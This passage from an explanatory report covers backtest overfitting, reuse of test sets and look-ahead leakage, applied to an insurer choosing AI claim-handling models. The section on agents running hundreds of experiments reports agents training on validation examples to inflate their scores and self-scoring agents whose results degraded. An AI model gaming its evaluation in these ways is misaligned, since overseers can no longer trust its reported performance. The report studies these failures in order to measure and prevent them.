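- the date, and who or what started the run, including runs that somebody abandoned

An overall score for each run is not enough, because nobody can split it by week afterwards. A trader can easily rerun an old rule, but the insurer may be unable to rerun a model that its supplier has withdrawn, so the saved answers may be the only evidence left.

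Gençay's system keeps a complete log because the search can obtain scores only from one evaluation program, which records the result for every strategy the language model proposes. The software then checks that the matrix has as many columns as the log has trials.

For summary figures, the team can adapt the DSR to accuracy. In the earlier example, luck alone raised the best of 50 equally good variants to about 84.5% on 400 claims. A winner that scores 86% beats that threshold by 0.8 standard errors, which gives a DSR equivalent of about 0.80. At 88%, the equivalent is about 0.98. The calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent, so it is too strict when the variants are similar. Gençay suggests corrections of this kind for coding agents and other automated searches, but has tested his system only on trading.

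Real logs may lack the Sharpe ratios needed to calculate their variance. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, used a log of 545 trials, but most had recorded other measures, so it took the variance from a theoretical formula. With only 139 test days, the threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year, and none of its strategies came near it. If the log is incomplete, a safer course is to follow *QuantCortex* (2026), which reports results and error margins only for the strategies it tested and does not correct for the wider search.

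### Where these measures go wrong

Bailey and colleagues warn that leaving out trials makes the PBO too low. In their simulations, going from 100 to 200 strategies raised the PBO by about 0.05 to 0.1, so an analyst who hid half of the 200 would understate it by that much. Deleting only the worst configurations makes the PBO too high instead, because it raises the median that the winner has to beat.

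The opposite trick is to add configurations that are bound to fail, which lowers the median so that any reasonable winner beats it easily. For this reason, Bailey and colleagues say that a guided search, in which each attempt builds on the last, should contribute only its final result to the matrix.

Gençay includes every step of the selection process. In one of his searches, the best of 102 trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in 2017–2021, against a threshold of 1.21, and a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 0.86. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 0.01, yet the Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 in 2022–2025. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could keep its high rank while losing nearly all its profit. In another search, the PBO was 0.11 for a strategy that lost money in both periods.

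A high PBO can be just as misleading. If all the configurations are equally good, the one that wins on one half of the data has no advantage on the other, so the PBO will be around 50% however good they are. The 2014 paper's rule of thumb is to reject a model if its PBO is above 5%, so a team that followed it would reject all 50 of the insurer's equally good variants.

Neither measure can detect errors in the data. Gençay gave one strategy access to the next day's returns, and it reached a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a DSR of 1.00. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* points out that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple trials and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in another backtesting program. Similarly, if the insurer's adjusters routinely deny a type of claim that the policy covers, a model that copies the mistake will rank high in every block. CSCV also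 cannot account for conditions that change after the last block.

Bailey and colleagues call using CSCV to guide the search a gross misuse. If the insurer's team kept changing its set of configurations until the PBO fell below 5%, the figure would mostly measure the team's persistence. The same applies to the DSR. Gençay's later study of searching agents tested what happens when a language model can see the threshold it has to beat. Near-copies made up 69% of the model's proposals when they could lower the threshold, 64% when the threshold could never fall, and 65% when the model saw only the raw scores. With three runs per condition, these differences could be due to chance.

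Using the threshold only to decide when to stop searching may be safer. In three of Gençay's searches, the agent stopped once its best score had not beaten the threshold for three trials in a row. These searches took 8 or 9 trials instead of about 100, and their strategies did not perform clearly worse on later data.

### Do the measures find real skill?

Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, mixed five profitable strategies with 35 worthless ones and compared two ways of choosing. The first always took the strategy with the best past Sharpe ratio. The second took the best of the strategies that passed four checks, including a DSR of at least 0.95, and chose nothing if none passed.

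When the planted profits were weak, at about 1.4 standard errors above zero, the first method picked a worthless strategy in 24% of runs. The checks eliminated these mistakes but accepted a strategy in only 4.7% of runs. When the top strategy was instead accepted at random equally rarely, 20% of the accepted strategies were worthless, so the checks did more than reduce the number of strategies accepted. With profits half as strong, the checks accepted a strategy in only 1.7% of runs, and 40% of those strategies were worthless.

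The checks were a hindrance when signals were stronger. In a simulation based on Chinese exchange-traded funds, with profits at 2.5 standard errors, always choosing the top strategy was wrong only 2% of the time, but the checks still rejected every strategy in about 60% of runs.

An early version of Zheng's checks rejected every strategy, including the profitable ones, because he had calculated the scores from total returns, in which market-wide swings hid the smaller differences between strategies. Once he subtracted the market's return, the checks found a strong signal in 98% of runs. The insurer could make a similar correction by scoring each configuration's gain over the insurer's current process on the same claims, which would cancel out the differences between easy and hard weeks.

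*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) combines the DSR, PBO, Hansen's test and two other checks into a single grade for Minerva, a commercial backtesting platform. On simulated data, the grade ranked a skilled strategy above an unskilled one 98.9% of the time. The DSR alone did so 98.8% of the time, so the other checks added almost nothing to the ranking.

On previously unused real market data, the rank correlation between the grade and later results was 0.013, or practically zero. Few strategies in that data seemed to have any lasting profit, so the correlation may be low because the strategies had little skill to detect, rather than because the grade is useless.

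Failing these tests is weak evidence against a strategy, particularly a slow one. Gençay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of later data before its profit is two standard errors above zero, even without correcting for the number of trials. The insurer handles tens of thousands of claims a year, so it does not have to wait that long.

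## How much overfitting is found in practice, in finance and in machine learning?

Much of the evidence so far comes from simulated returns or from a handful of strategies. Several researchers have collected hundreds of real strategies and compared each one's backtest with how it performed afterwards.

### Trading strategies after the backtest

Quantopian ran a website where anyone could write a trading algorithm, backtest it and enter it in contests for the company's money. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 algorithms from the site in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, each with at least six months of data from after its author finished it. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variance in later performance, so the correlation between the two was below 0.16.

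The short follow-up partly explains that weak result. Over six months, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.7, even an analyst who knew every true ratio could explain only about 20% of the variance in the six-month results. There was also more direct evidence of overfitting: the more backtests an author had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of its backtests. Volatility and the largest past loss predicted later performance better than the Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model that combined many such measures explained 17% of the variance on held-out algorithms.

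In the forum discussion of the paper, the winner of Quantopian's first contest described his method. He searched the web for lists of the best-performing shares of the backtest period, bought those, and tuned one setting. The algorithm performed very well during the month of the contest, but its performance then collapsed.

Professionals' backtests also tend to overstate live performance. Investment banks sell "alternative beta" strategies, which trade by fixed rules meant to earn a known type of return, such as that on cheap shares. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtests of 215 such strategies with their live results. According to LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, the median Sharpe ratio fell 73%, from 1.20 in the backtests to 0.31 live. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live periods 4.6 years. Only 18 strategies matched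 or beat their backtests, and 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios. LeCompte notes that the common practice of halving a backtested Sharpe ratio would still have overestimated live performance.

Selecting the best of many strategies could by itself produce a gap this large. Over 10.7 years the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.31, so a gap of 0.89 is 2.9 standard errors. Luck would typically lift the best of 300 independent, equally good strategies by roughly that much, but banks do not publish how many strategies they tried.

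The financial crisis of 2008–2009 is another possible cause. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez therefore compared only the last three years before each launch with the first three years after it. *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62%. The check is imperfect, because 96 of the strategies went live between 2005 and 2009, and many of those went through the crisis in their first three years. Complexity gives better evidence of overfitting. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) reports that the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. More rules and settings give a designer more ways to fit noise, whereas there is no obvious reason for a crisis to hurt complex strategies more.

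Strategies built from identical data can also perform very differently. Guecioueur (2023), in *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*, studied a dozen contests on Quantiacs, a platform similar to Quantopian. All entrants in a contest had the same data, and nobody could change a strategy once the contest began. In many contests the median entrant had a negative Sharpe ratio, while in ten contests the top tenth exceeded 1.4. Entrants did better as they gained experience, so the spread reflects skill as well as luck.

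### Overfitting and competition

A strategy can also fail because other investors copy it. Published academic studies help to separate this from overfitting, because each has a date when its data ended and a date when other people could read it.

Finance researchers look for predictors (also called factors), which are company characteristics associated with higher later returns. To test one, they usually simulate buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies and tracked each through three periods: the years covered by the original study's data, the years from then until publication, and the years after publication.

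The average predictor earned 0.58% a month in the original sample. Its return was 26% lower between the end of that sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication, both relative to the original sample. Any luck that helped a predictor get published should not carry over to later data, so the full effect of overfitting should appear before publication. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that overfitting can explain, since some traders may have read early drafts and begun trading on the predictors, which would also have reduced the returns.

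They attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who learned of the predictor from the publication. Consistent with this, trading in the relevant shares rose after publication, as did bets against shares predicted to do badly. Returns also fell less where the shares were risky or hard to trade, traits that deter competing investors.

Most organisations don't face this kind of competition. An insurer's model that can recognise inflated roofing bills doesn't get worse at it when a rival's model can do the same. Fraud is an exception, because people who file false claims can learn what a model flags. The 26% fall is therefore a better guide for the insurer than the 58% fall.

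The 73% fall for bank strategies reflects both overfitting and competition, in unknown proportions. It is also a fall in Sharpe ratios, while McLean and Pontiff measured returns. Part of the difference probably arises because the academic studies covered 27 years on average, and luck affects results less over that period than over the bank strategies' 10.7 years.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper from the investment firm CFM, tries to predict how much of its Sharpe ratio a published strategy will lose. It reports that the year of publication explains 30% of the variance, with the loss growing by 5 percentage points for each later year. This effect could reflect competition or overfitting, since both competition and the number of earlier attempts have grown over time. The other important variables, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, relate to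 overfitting. This agrees with the finding on complex bank strategies.

### Do published findings replicate?

The dispute over published predictors of returns, known as factors, began with how many had been tried. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted 316 factors in 313 papers and assumed that researchers had tried many more without publishing them. Researchers usually divide a factor's average return by its standard error to get a t-ratio, and accept the factor if the ratio exceeds 2.0, which happens about 5% of the time for a worthless factor. Harvey and colleagues proposed a threshold of 3.0, which a worthless factor passes about 0.3% of the time, and concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

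Harvey and colleagues give an invented example in which researchers test 700 factors, of which 150 are real. The researchers publish the 100 that pass, and 50 of those are worthless. Another 100 real factors are among the 600 left unpublished. Readers cannot tell which half of the published factors is real. Harvey and colleagues consider new data the cleanest remedy but note that it takes years to accumulate.

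Chen and Zimmermann (2021), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, partly because they defined replication differently. They tried to reproduce the original results with the original methods. Of the 161 predictors that were clearly significant in the original papers, 98% again had t-ratios above 1.96.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, built all factors the same way and counted how many earned a statistically significant return. They started from a 2020 study by Hou, Xue and Zhang, in which only 35% of factors passed, and showed how that figure changes with each choice of method.

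| Method | Share of factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's study | 35% |
| Jensen and colleagues' US data, with a longer sample, more factors and different construction | 55.6% |
| Same, without factors that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Same, counting only return that market risk does not explain | 82.4% |
| Same, with a standard correction for multiple tests | 75.6% |
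| A Bayesian model of all factors together | 82.4% |
| The Bayesian model with data from 93 countries | 82.4% |

The largest step, 21 points, comes from changing the quantity tested. Hou, Xue and Zhang tested a factor's raw return, while Jensen and colleagues tested its alpha, the return left after subtracting what its exposure to the whole market would earn. They argue that the claims in economic theory are about alpha, so a factor can fail a test of raw return and still support the theory behind it.

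Their Bayesian model begins by assuming that every alpha is zero, which pulls all the estimates down. It also shares information across related factors, which makes each estimate more precise. The two effects happen to cancel out. The paper discloses that Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods.

Chen (2021), *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, calculates that at least 75% of the published findings are real. A rough calculation shows why the share is unlikely to be small. Worthless factors pass a t-ratio of 2.0 about 5% of the time, so researchers would have had to try around 7,000 of them to produce 316 by luck. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) also reports that published t-ratios tend to be far above 2.0, which luck would produce even more rarely. Chen attributes the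 disagreement with Harvey and colleagues to their use of "false" for any factor below their higher threshold. A factor with a t-ratio of 2.5 misses that threshold but may well be real.

Reproducing a result on the same data cannot reveal overfitting. Anyone who repeated the search for trading rules on the same random walk would find the same worthless rule. Chen and Zimmermann's 98% therefore shows that the original calculations were sound, but it is weak evidence on whether the findings were luck. Results from other countries and later years test that more directly. Jensen and colleagues find that factors with a higher alpha in the original sample generally have a higher one afterwards, but that alphas shrink somewhat more than their model predicts.

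A good explanation for a predictor seems to offer little protection against a later decline in its returns. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) compares published predictors with strategies mined by a mechanical search, which tried 29,000 accounting-based strategies and kept those with t-ratios above 2.0. After the sample period, the mined strategies earned about as much as the published, peer-reviewed ones. Returns on predictors that academics had explained as a reward for risk declined at least as much as returns on the rest. So if somebody explained why one of the insurer's configurations won only after seeing the scores, the explanation would be weak evidence that its lead will last.

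Both sides of the dispute accept that returns shrink after the original sample and that many predictors still earn something. On this evidence, overfitting accounts for up to about a quarter of the typical published return, and probably more for strategies that banks chose using shorter backtests.

### Reused test sets in machine learning

For years, machine-learning researchers trained thousands of models, compared them on the same few public test sets, and used each result to choose the next experiment, a practice the finance literature warns against.

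Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) checked for overfitting on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that a model must sort into ten classes. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, they collected new photographs by a procedure as close as possible to the original. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models, but it fell less for newer models than for older ones. If repeated testing on the original photographs had caused the fall, the newer models should have lost more accuracy, because they came after more rounds of selection. The researchers attributed the fall to small differences between the old and new photographs.

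*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the exercise on ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes. Accuracy again fell, but the order of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one on the new test. Reusing a test can therefore lead to the right choice of model and still overstate its accuracy. The insurer might choose its best configuration correctly and still see accuracy next year below the 91% it reported to management.

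Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, provides a second check. Entrants see a public leaderboard while they work, but a separate test set decides the final ranking. A 2019 study by Roelofs and others compared the public and final results of over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Chatbot Arena is a less reassuring case, and only partly because of luck in choosing among private variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of the data from the site's user votes, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a test of similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and they disclose this.

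Training on Arena data does improve a model's answers to Arena-style questions, and the higher score misleads only people who take it as a measure of general quality. An insurer that trains a model on its own claims wants this specialisation, provided the test claims resemble the ones it will receive. Private selection has no such benefit, and the researchers recommend that the site publish every score, including those of variants a company decides not to release.

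### Agents that run hundreds of experiments

The studies of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle covered work by human researchers. An AI agent can test hundreds of models against one validation set (examples used to compare models during development). Two experiments from 2026 tested what happens when one does.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents eight tasks, including predicting income from census data, classifying images and training a small language model. In each run, an agent repeatedly wrote training code and received a validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. The researchers also scored the models on a holdout that the agent never saw. On all eight tasks, the validation and holdout scores stayed close.

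Bertran and colleagues think this happened because good solutions are simple to describe. They had a language model compress the agent's best strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens, then gave the note to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The fresh agent's model matched the original, within a 5% margin, in 38 of 41 cases. The note is too short to hold the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so most of the original model's performance can't have come from fitting them.

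They also tried telling the agent only whether each new model beat the previous best. Agents with this yes-or-no feedback did at least as well on the holdout as agents that saw the full scores. The restriction also allows a mathematical limit on overfitting:

gap ≤ √( ln(2N / δ) / 2n )

The gap is the difference between the model's validation accuracy and its true accuracy. *n* is the number of validation examples, *N* is the number of different feedback histories the agent could have received, and δ is the accepted chance that the gap exceeds the limit. An agent that submits 50 models could reach its seventh improvement through about 14 million histories. With 5,000 examples and a 5% total chance of exceeding the limit, split across seven improvements, the limit is 4.7 percentage points. The actual gaps on five classification tasks were between 0 and 1.9 points.

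The number of examples matters much more than the number of histories, which enters the formula only through its logarithm. The formula gives about 17 points with 400 examples and about one with 100,000. It assumes that the validation examples are independent and come from the same source as future cases.

Bertran and colleagues then removed the safeguards. They let the agents read the validation examples, told them to maximise the validation score by any means, and in several tasks made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 models saved along the way, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents then tried to reproduce all 102 models from short notes. The false gains disappeared, so this check caught all 38 models, but it also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

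*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 Kaggle competitions for up to 72 hours. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, their performance peaked early and then declined. The decline disappeared when a separate program scored every model on a fixed set of examples with hidden answers and a further set was used to make the final choice. This change also raised the agents' average position by 13 percentile points after 24 hours and by 18 after 72.

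Choosing the final model on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to noisy evaluation, such as lucky data splits and bugs that produced perfect scores, rather than to agents memorising the data. These two causes need different remedies, but selecting a model because of a lucky split is still backtest overfitting. An agent that picks its own validation split is like a trader who picks the years for a backtest.

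*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that current research agents mostly don't correct for multiple tests or disclose every test they attempted.

### Which field does the insurer resemble?

Reused tests did much less harm in machine learning than in finance for three reasons. The first is that the signal in machine learning is stronger. A trading rule with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 makes money on only about 52.5% of days if its returns follow a bell curve, so a slightly better rule is hard to tell from a lucky one. Improvements in machine learning are often large enough that feedback of only "better" or "not better" can guide the search, as the experiment with yes-or-no feedback showed.

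Test size also differs. Five years of daily prices give about 1,260 returns, and nobody can collect more for the same years. The validation sets in the agent experiments had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples on most tasks.

The third difference is how much the candidates resemble each other. McLean and Pontiff found an average correlation of only 0.033 between the returns of their predictors, so each new predictor was a nearly independent chance to get a good result by luck. Jensen and colleagues sort factors into 13 highly correlated groups, but most pairs of factors come from different groups. Machine-learning models, by contrast, tend to get the same examples right and wrong. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Mania and others that such agreement limits the damage from reusing a test set.

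The insurer's case is closer to machine learning than to finance when its team scores the configurations on the whole holdout. The holdout contains about 100,000 claims if the company's 400,000 files are spread evenly over eight years. If all 60 configurations truly agreed with the adjusters on 91% of claims, choosing the highest scorer would inflate the result by only about 0.2 points. The inflation would be even smaller because the configurations share base models and training files.

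The insurer's risk of overfitting is closer to that in finance when few cases are relevant. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 claims are proven frauds, and every configuration truly catches 70% of them. The best of 60 independent configurations would then appear to catch about 75%. The same problem arises if experts relabel a sample of 400 claims because they don't trust the adjusters' decisions, or if the team is choosing between final candidates that differ by half a point.

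A test is also smaller than it looks when many of its claims share a cause. An insurer with ten thousand hail claims from three storms can learn a lot about those storms but little about the next one. An analyst with thousands of daily prices but only a few market crashes has the same problem.

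## How do later facts get into a test on past records?

Each claim file in the insurer's holdout contains everything the company ever learned about the claim, including what it learned after the adjuster decided whether to pay. Even if the decision is removed from the file, the model may still use information about its consequences. This is look-ahead leakage, which occurs when a test of a past decision uses information that was not available when the decision was made.

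The measures of overfitting can't detect it, because a leak raises a model's score in every part of the data.

Leakage is common in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found it in 294 papers across 17 fields, though their wider definition also covers other ways of mixing training and test data. When they corrected such errors in studies that predicted civil wars, complex models did no better than much older statistical ones.

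### Changing the future to find a leak

Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, turns the definition into a test. Take a decision with as-of date *t*, change any data that became available after *t*, and run the system again. The decision must stay the same:

d(t, I) = d(t, I′) whenever I and I′ agree on everything available by *t*

Here I and I′ are two versions of the archive, and d(t, I) is the decision the system makes for date *t* when it runs on version I. The idea comes from computer security, where a program does not leak a secret if changing the secret never changes what an outsider can see. In a backtest, the secret is the information from after date *t*.

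The insurer's team could run this test on a claim that an adjuster decided on 3 March 2024. In a copy of the archive, they would change every entry dated after 3 March, for example by deleting an appeal or replacing a payment with a refusal. If the model's recommendation changes, the model was using later facts. The team first has to hold the model's random choices constant, because a language model can otherwise give two different answers to the same file.

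If altering the later data changes a recommendation, there is a leak, but an unchanged recommendation proves little, because a different alteration might have changed it. Fonseca planted 33 leaks in trading pipelines, the chains of steps that turn raw data into decisions. A detector that ran each pipeline twice with different future data missed 18 of them. Another kind of detector, which split the data into windows in several ways and looked for inconsistent results, missed all 33.

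Fonseca's alternative is a checker that inspects the steps without running them. For each value, it tracks the latest date of any data that could have entered the calculation. Suppose a step adds up a claim's repair bills in June and saves the total under the claim's opening date in January. Going by the saved date alone, a test as of March would accept that total, but the checker keeps the June date attached to it. The checker caught all the planted leaks.

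Fonseca proves that no program can certify every pipeline, because in some of them the data values themselves determine when a piece of data counts as available. The checker therefore accepts only pipelines in which something other than the data values, such as a publication schedule, fixes those dates. It rejects some harmless pipelines, such as one that reads a later figure and multiplies it by zero. It also does not verify the dates supplied with the data, and it cannot detect facts that a language model learned in training.

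### What finance does about restated accounts

Every piece of data has a date it describes and a date it became available, which Fonseca calls reference time and availability. The difference matters for company accounts, for example.

Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December 2022. On 20 February 2023 it reports a profit of $100 million for the year. In August it finds an accounting error and restates the profit as $70 million. An ordinary database overwrites the original figure, so it now contains only the $70 million. A backtest that picks shares as of 31 March 2023 would read that figure and avoid the company months before anyone knew about the error.

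Finance answered with point-in-time databases, which keep every version of a figure along with the date it became public. For this company, the database has two entries for 2022:

| Year described | Profit | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $100 million | 20 February 2023 |
| 2022 | $70 million | 14 August 2023 |

A query as of 31 March 2023 returns a 2022 profit of $100 million, but a query as of 15 January 2023 returns no profit figure for 2022, although the year had already ended.

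Accurate dates in the database don't help if the backtest handles them carelessly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured how much several such mistakes matter. They built a clean backtest for large US and Chinese companies, tested yearly from 2016 to 2024. It uses information up to the close of one day and buys at the next morning's opening price. They then broke one rule at a time and kept everything else the same, including the split between training and test years.

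The clean backtest used ridge regression, a simple linear model, to predict five-day returns on US shares. It had a Sharpe ratio of 0.68.

| Rule broken | Change in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Rolling averages include the next three days | +19.43 |
| The backtest buys at the morning's opening price but uses data from that whole day | +21.65 |
| Averages for rescaling the data come from the full record, including the test years | 0.00 |
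| Estimates of which shares move together use future returns | −0.05 |
| The backtest buys at the same closing price that it uses to choose shares | −0.03 |

The two large changes come from data that include the return being predicted. The next three days of prices cover the day on which the portfolio earns its next return, but a fifteen-year average barely helps predict which share will rise tomorrow. Across four more complex models, the three weaker violations raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.11 or less on average. A few individual results rose by up to 0.48, though, which matters because no ratio was above 0.93 without a violation.

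Zhang and colleagues also altered the future data, much as Fonseca's definition requires. The clean backtest's scores did not change, but the scores of the version with forward-looking averages changed a lot. The insurer could copy the whole design by testing its model once on complete files and then once for each suspect field, with only that field removed. A large fall in the score would show which field to check first, although a field can also matter for legitimate reasons.

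### Overwritten fields and later notes

Most business software works like the ordinary database in the accounts example. It stores the current state of a record and discards earlier ones.

One such field in the insurer's files is the reserve, the amount the company sets aside to pay a claim. Adjusters revise the reserve as they learn more, and set it to zero when they deny the claim. A model that reads the finished file can learn that a reserve of zero means "deny". The notes cause the same problem, because an adjuster's note from March may be in the same text box as one from June that reads "appeal upheld, paid in full".

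These leaks damage the model as well as its score. During training, the model learns to rely more on the reserve and less on the photographs and the policy. New claims never arrive with a reserve of zero, so in live use the model would lack its best clue and might rarely recommend a denial.

Sahu and Arora (2026), in *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?*, describe how Microsoft rebuilds old records to test AI assistants. Their example is a fictional incident that their system generated. A payments service starts failing at 18:42. The engineer on call acknowledges the alert at 18:47 and adds a note at 19:05 linking the errors to a recent configuration change. He and his colleagues propose a fix at 20:10, add it to the code at 20:38 and close the incident at 20:55.

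At 19:05 the engineer asks an AI assistant for the status of the incident and whether a fix is in progress. The correct answer is that he has acknowledged the incident, but nobody has found the root cause and there is no fix yet. But the usual test environment is a single copy of the company's data, frozen after the incident ended, where the status is "resolved". Grading against that copy marks the correct answer wrong and accepts "resolved".

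Deleting every record created after 19:05 would not solve the problem. The incident's record dates from 18:42, so it would stay, with the resolution inside it. Sahu and Arora therefore rebuild each record field by field:

| Field | Final record | Record at 19:05 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 10 entries | 3 entries | Drop later entries |
| Time resolved | 20:55 | blank | Blank any later time |
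| Root cause | full explanation | blank | Blank if the time resolved is blank |
| Status | resolved | acknowledged | Work out from the remaining timeline |
| Description | mentions the fix | mentions a suspected configuration change | Reword if it refers to later events |

They write the procedure as ρ(a, t) = Λ(D(a, t), t), where *a* is a record and *t* is the as-of date. D applies the exact rules in the first three rows. Λ is a language model that handles only the fields that need judgement, such as the last two. Because a language model's output can vary from run to run, the system rebuilds the records for every moment on the timeline in advance and stores the results, so tests of different assistants use identical data.

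The system also restores each person's access to records as it was at the time. The engineer and his manager can see the incident's record at 19:05, but a product manager who hears about it only by email would see nothing until 21:00. Access at the insurer is similarly divided if its fraud unit keeps files that adjusters can't open.

Sahu and Arora name two open problems: how much the language model should reword, and how to check that a rebuilt record is faithful. Checking is harder for a real archive than for a generated one, because every event in a generated archive has a known time. A language model that has read how a record ends may also keep only the early clues that turned out to matter, which would leave a hint of the outcome in the text.

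The insurer can recover the reserve's earlier values only if its software kept a log of changes or old backups survive. If neither exists, the safest course is to remove the field from both training and testing. The insurer can also start logging changes now, so that tests in a few years will have point-in-time records.

### Traces of the decision

A record can be accurate for its date and still reveal the answer, because it shows what an expert already suspected. The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors must treat quickly.

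Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for hospital records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It is a regression model that updates each patient's risk score every 15 or 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they suspect sepsis.

Wong, Otles and colleagues ran the first large outside test on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, published as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model's AUROC, which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, while sending alerts for 18% of all patients.

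Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model could detect sepsis before doctors suspected it. They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each patient they noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that somebody suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They calculated the model's accuracy three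 times, each time with a different cutoff in the patient's stay.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Epic's sepsis model was no better than chance before doctors acted. Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the health data reflect doctors' suspicions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients.

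Some of the fall occurs because a hospital knows less about a patient early in the stay. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used only facts such as vital signs and age. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when the test stopped at the first sign of treatment, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So perhaps three-fifths of the fall in Epic's AUROC came from having less information, and the rest from relying on what doctors had done. This division is rough because the two models differ in other ways.

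The Epic model would pass Fonseca's test at the moment of each score, because it never used data from after that moment. But to be useful, a warning has to come before a doctor recognises sepsis, and most of the model's accuracy came later. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

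Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each hospital fine-tunes it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems after the new version went live. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first sign of treatment. The older version did worse at every site.

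This is good evidence that the second version can rank patients by risk before doctors act. The software calculated the scores in real time, so the inputs could not include later facts. But the study's definition of sepsis requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

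Later facts can also enter through the way results are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. The per-patient figure uses each patient's highest score, which nobody can identify until the period is over. The inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), so traces of treatment can reach the model. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

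An engineer's inspection is the insurer's equivalent of a blood culture. Adjusters order one mainly when a claim looks suspicious, so a file with an inspection report is likely to end in "investigate" or "deny". A model that has learned this will agree with the adjusters, but only after they have done the difficult work of spotting the suspicious claims. The insurer wants recommendations on new claims, so the as-of date should be the day a claim arrives, when the file contains little more than the form, the policy and the photographs.

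### Search tools that find the answer

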